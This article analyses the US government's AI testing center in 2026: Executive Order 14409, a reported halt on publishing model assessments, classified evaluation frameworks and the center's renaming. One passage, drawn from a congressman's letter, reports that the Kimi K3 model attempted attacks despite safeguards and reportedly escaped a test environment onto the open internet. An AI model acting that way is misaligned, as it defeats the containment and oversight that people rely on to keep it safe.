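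On 5 May, CAISI, now led by Burns's successor, Chris Fall, announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fall said they would "help us scale our work in the public interest". By 11 May the announcement had been removed. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link led to an error message that afternoon and later to the center's website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions. A month later, the Journal's sources said that White House officials had told the center to take the page down while they completed the executive order.

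Reuters' reporters confirmed the removal by checking the website themselves, but the reason for it is less certain. The announcement said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations but gave no test results, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone cancelled the agreements. Officials took down a statement about the center's role but left up its latest findings about a model. The center's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published four days before the announcement, was still on NIST's news list in early June.

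### What the executive order assigns

Trump called off an earlier signing of the order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Brennan Center says an earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the signed version allows 30. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, reports that a leaked draft Politico published on 22 May was nearly identical to the final text.

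The final text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main clauses on models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to jointly develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.

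The three agencies were also to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The company and the government would choose those partners together. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA also issues instructions for defending civilian government systems and helps organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools.

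The order does not mention the US center. The three agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The Brennan Center doubted that those agencies were ready for the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI.

The order also does not ban publication, although several of its terms favour secrecy. The benchmarking process is classified. The agencies may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to share assessments with the public. Any access a company gives to a covered model is subject to "nondisclosure requirements" and protections for the company's intellectual property.

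These terms don't cover most of what the center had been publishing. The classified process covers hacking, not censorship, cost, biology or general ability. The nondisclosure terms apply to models that companies hand over, but the center can download open-weight models without anyone's permission. The order also doesn't change other agencies' legal authority. If officials told the center to stop publishing model assessments altogether, they went well beyond the order's text.

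It is also unclear who could relax the secrecy. In his June letter to the White House, Senator Budd wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order clearly lets the director decide which models are covered, but the decision about sharing may belong to the three agencies together.

### The reported instruction to stop

According to the Journal, the officials who told the center to stop included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The halt was to last while the administration implemented the executive order. Meanwhile, the center continued to test models internally and work with other agencies.

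The Journal attributed all this to "people familiar with the matter". It also reported that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing. Some of the Journal's sources may therefore have lost an argument and had a reason to present the instruction as an attack on the center. The account could still be true, but their possible motive is a reason to be careful about what it says of the instruction's scope and purpose.

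Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, was the only named official who replied. She said the entire administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross, but did not confirm or deny the halt. The lack of a denial slightly supports the report, since the White House could easily have denied a false one.

Later references to the halt add less confirmation than they seem to. Budd's letter cites the Journal, and Representative Ro Khanna's August letter to Lutnick cites the Journal and Transformer. Budd, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, both took the report seriously, but neither claimed to have seen the instruction or spoken to anyone who had received it. Reuters' check in May was independent, but it concerned the missing announcement.

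The report is probably right that officials told the center to stop publishing. The exact terms of that instruction matter more, but they are unknown. "While the order is implemented" could mean until the 60-day deadline on 1 August, or for as long as the new testing system operates. A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished the framework on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). If the halt was tied to the 1 August deadline, it should have ended in August.

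### Two reports in July

The center published a new assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, before the deadline. It came out on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, and a joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The Kimi K3 report might be a special case, because the UK institute had its own reasons to publish, but that would not explain the GLM-5.2 report, which the center produced alone.

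It also included CAISI's scores for named American models on building software attacks, a subject close to the core of what the executive order classified. Whatever officials told CAISI in June, it could still publish at least some cyber results and some scores for American models.

The instruction may have covered only reports devoted to American models. Officials may have approved the two July reports as exceptions, or the halt may have ended by mid-July. All three explanations fit the public evidence. On 26 June, three weeks before the GLM-5.2 report appeared, Budd had asked in a letter for publication to continue, but this timing doesn't show that the letter had any effect.

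If the instruction covered only American models, its effect on the center's publications would be almost impossible to see, because the center had not published a report devoted to an American model since its first renaming. But the center might have planned such a report for the summer, in which case officials would have prevented a change of practice.

The lack of new reports after July is not strong evidence of a halt either. The center's first three reports on Chinese models came 73 and then 140 days apart, and the GLM-5.2 report followed 77 days later. By 24 November, 124 days had passed since the Kimi K3 report. That is a long gap, but it is shorter than the 140 days between the December 2025 and May 2026 reports, when nobody had reported any order to stop.

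### The case for secrecy

No official has publicly defended the halt, so the reasons for it can only be inferred from the executive order and from officials' broader aims. The White House wrote in the order that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". According to the Journal, Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for model testing to give more weight to security. Anthropic's Mythos had made the concern urgent because it could find and exploit flaws in software that hospitals, banks and governments use.

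There are good reasons to keep methods and certain findings secret. Publishing them could help attackers, and a developer who knew the benchmark and the threshold could tune a model to score just below that threshold.

These are weaker reasons to withhold a summary. The UK institute's reports give success rates without such details. A hostile government can also download a Chinese open-weight model and run its own tests, so keeping the American results secret mainly deprives American users of a warning.

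Budd accepted much of the security case. He praised the NSA's expertise and mentioned the risk that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models' training data. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, and that companies learn from having both the NSA and the center at work. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible", which leaves officials to decide how much can be published.

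The companies' position on the center was mixed. OpenAI called for giving it more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the center could run sophisticated tests. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release. A developer could therefore prefer the center to the NSA as a tester and still not want the center to publish more.

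### Khanna's questions

In his 13 August letter to Lutnick, Khanna complained about the missing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He thought the topic had become more urgent, and quoted a Communist Party journal's editor who called AI an "action tool". In Khanna's view, such tools would let the party deliver its messages directly to audiences abroad.

He also wrote that the missing results left a critical gap for the US government. But if the center still runs the tests and sends the results to other agencies, only the public lacks them.

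Khanna mostly asked Lutnick to justify other actions: the removal of both directors, the deletion of the May announcement and the block on publishing assessments. His account of the directors' departures is inconsistent. Early in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned in July, three months after taking the post, but in the questions he wrote that press reports showed the White House had "ousted" both men. The web address of the article he cited on Fall's departure refers to a resignation, and he gave no evidence of pressure.

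Khanna also did not explain how a center that was blocked from publishing had produced the Kimi K3 report, which he quoted twice. He used the report to argue that the center needed a permanent director. His reasons were that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks and that a researcher had since reported that the model had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was also running the center.

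Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. No public reply from Lutnick is known.

### Who checks the testers

Publication would also allow outsiders to find mistakes in the government's tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. Liu did not discuss the reported halt.

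Liu proposed adding independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. She also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to powerful models.

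The proposal could make the tests more accurate, but it would not make many results public, because the assessors would work inside the classified system. They would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because Liu wanted them appointed by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners is the part of her plan that would help outsiders most.

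On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, a Commerce Department bureau directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards. Without a published assessment, nobody outside the government and the companies could judge whether the loophole was serious enough to justify the order.

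### The unpublished testing framework

The secrecy of the new testing framework is better documented than the halt. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that on 4 August officials briefed a handful of technology companies on the framework and told them it would not become public (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). The same officials planned a public event to promote it. Some in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review whose rules they had not seen.

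Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the system a "de facto licensing regime". The executive order rules out a compulsory licence, so he was wrong if he meant a legal one. But a voluntary review can work much like a licence if refusing it is dangerous enough, and the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models gave companies a reason to fear releasing a model over the government's objections.

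CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. He called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. The White House did not respond to CBS's requests for comment.

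Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The readable parts showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, were involved. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, said that secret criteria invite corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

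The group reached an agreement with the administration over the records in September. Around the end of October, however, Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director, wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had also asked companies that autumn to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. These two decisions make the Journal's account of Cairncross's role in June more believable, though they don't prove it.

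### A second new name

Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. By 30 September NIST had changed the title of its main AI page to "Super intelligence". The center changed its name again at about the same time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact date is uncertain, but the press was using the new abbreviation in October.

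The renaming seems to have changed mostly the vocabulary. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the tasks that Lutnick had set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". As before, they included no instruction to publish results. The reported halt began about four months before the renaming, so the new name cannot have caused it.

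The lines of authority may have changed more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP didn't identify the office, so it is unclear whether the office is connected with the Force.

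Critics told the AP that the White House might have the center's findings altered or muted to suit the technology industry, though the story gives no example of this. Supporters of the arrangement thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, because an office close to the president could increase the center's budget and also delay a report that embarrasses an American company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that decisions of such public importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

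The AP also reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research", but it gave no date for this and did not mention the two reports from July. It dated Congress's questions to August, although Budd had written in June. The claim that publication stopped is plausible for the months since July but too broad for the whole period since the Journal's story.

There is little sign that the center has published anything newer. On 24 November its official page featured the GLM-5.2 report as news but did not include the more recent Kimi K3 report, so the page is not a reliable guide to the center's latest work. The House committees' November remark about a Zhipu model is too vague to show that the center had published a newer assessment.
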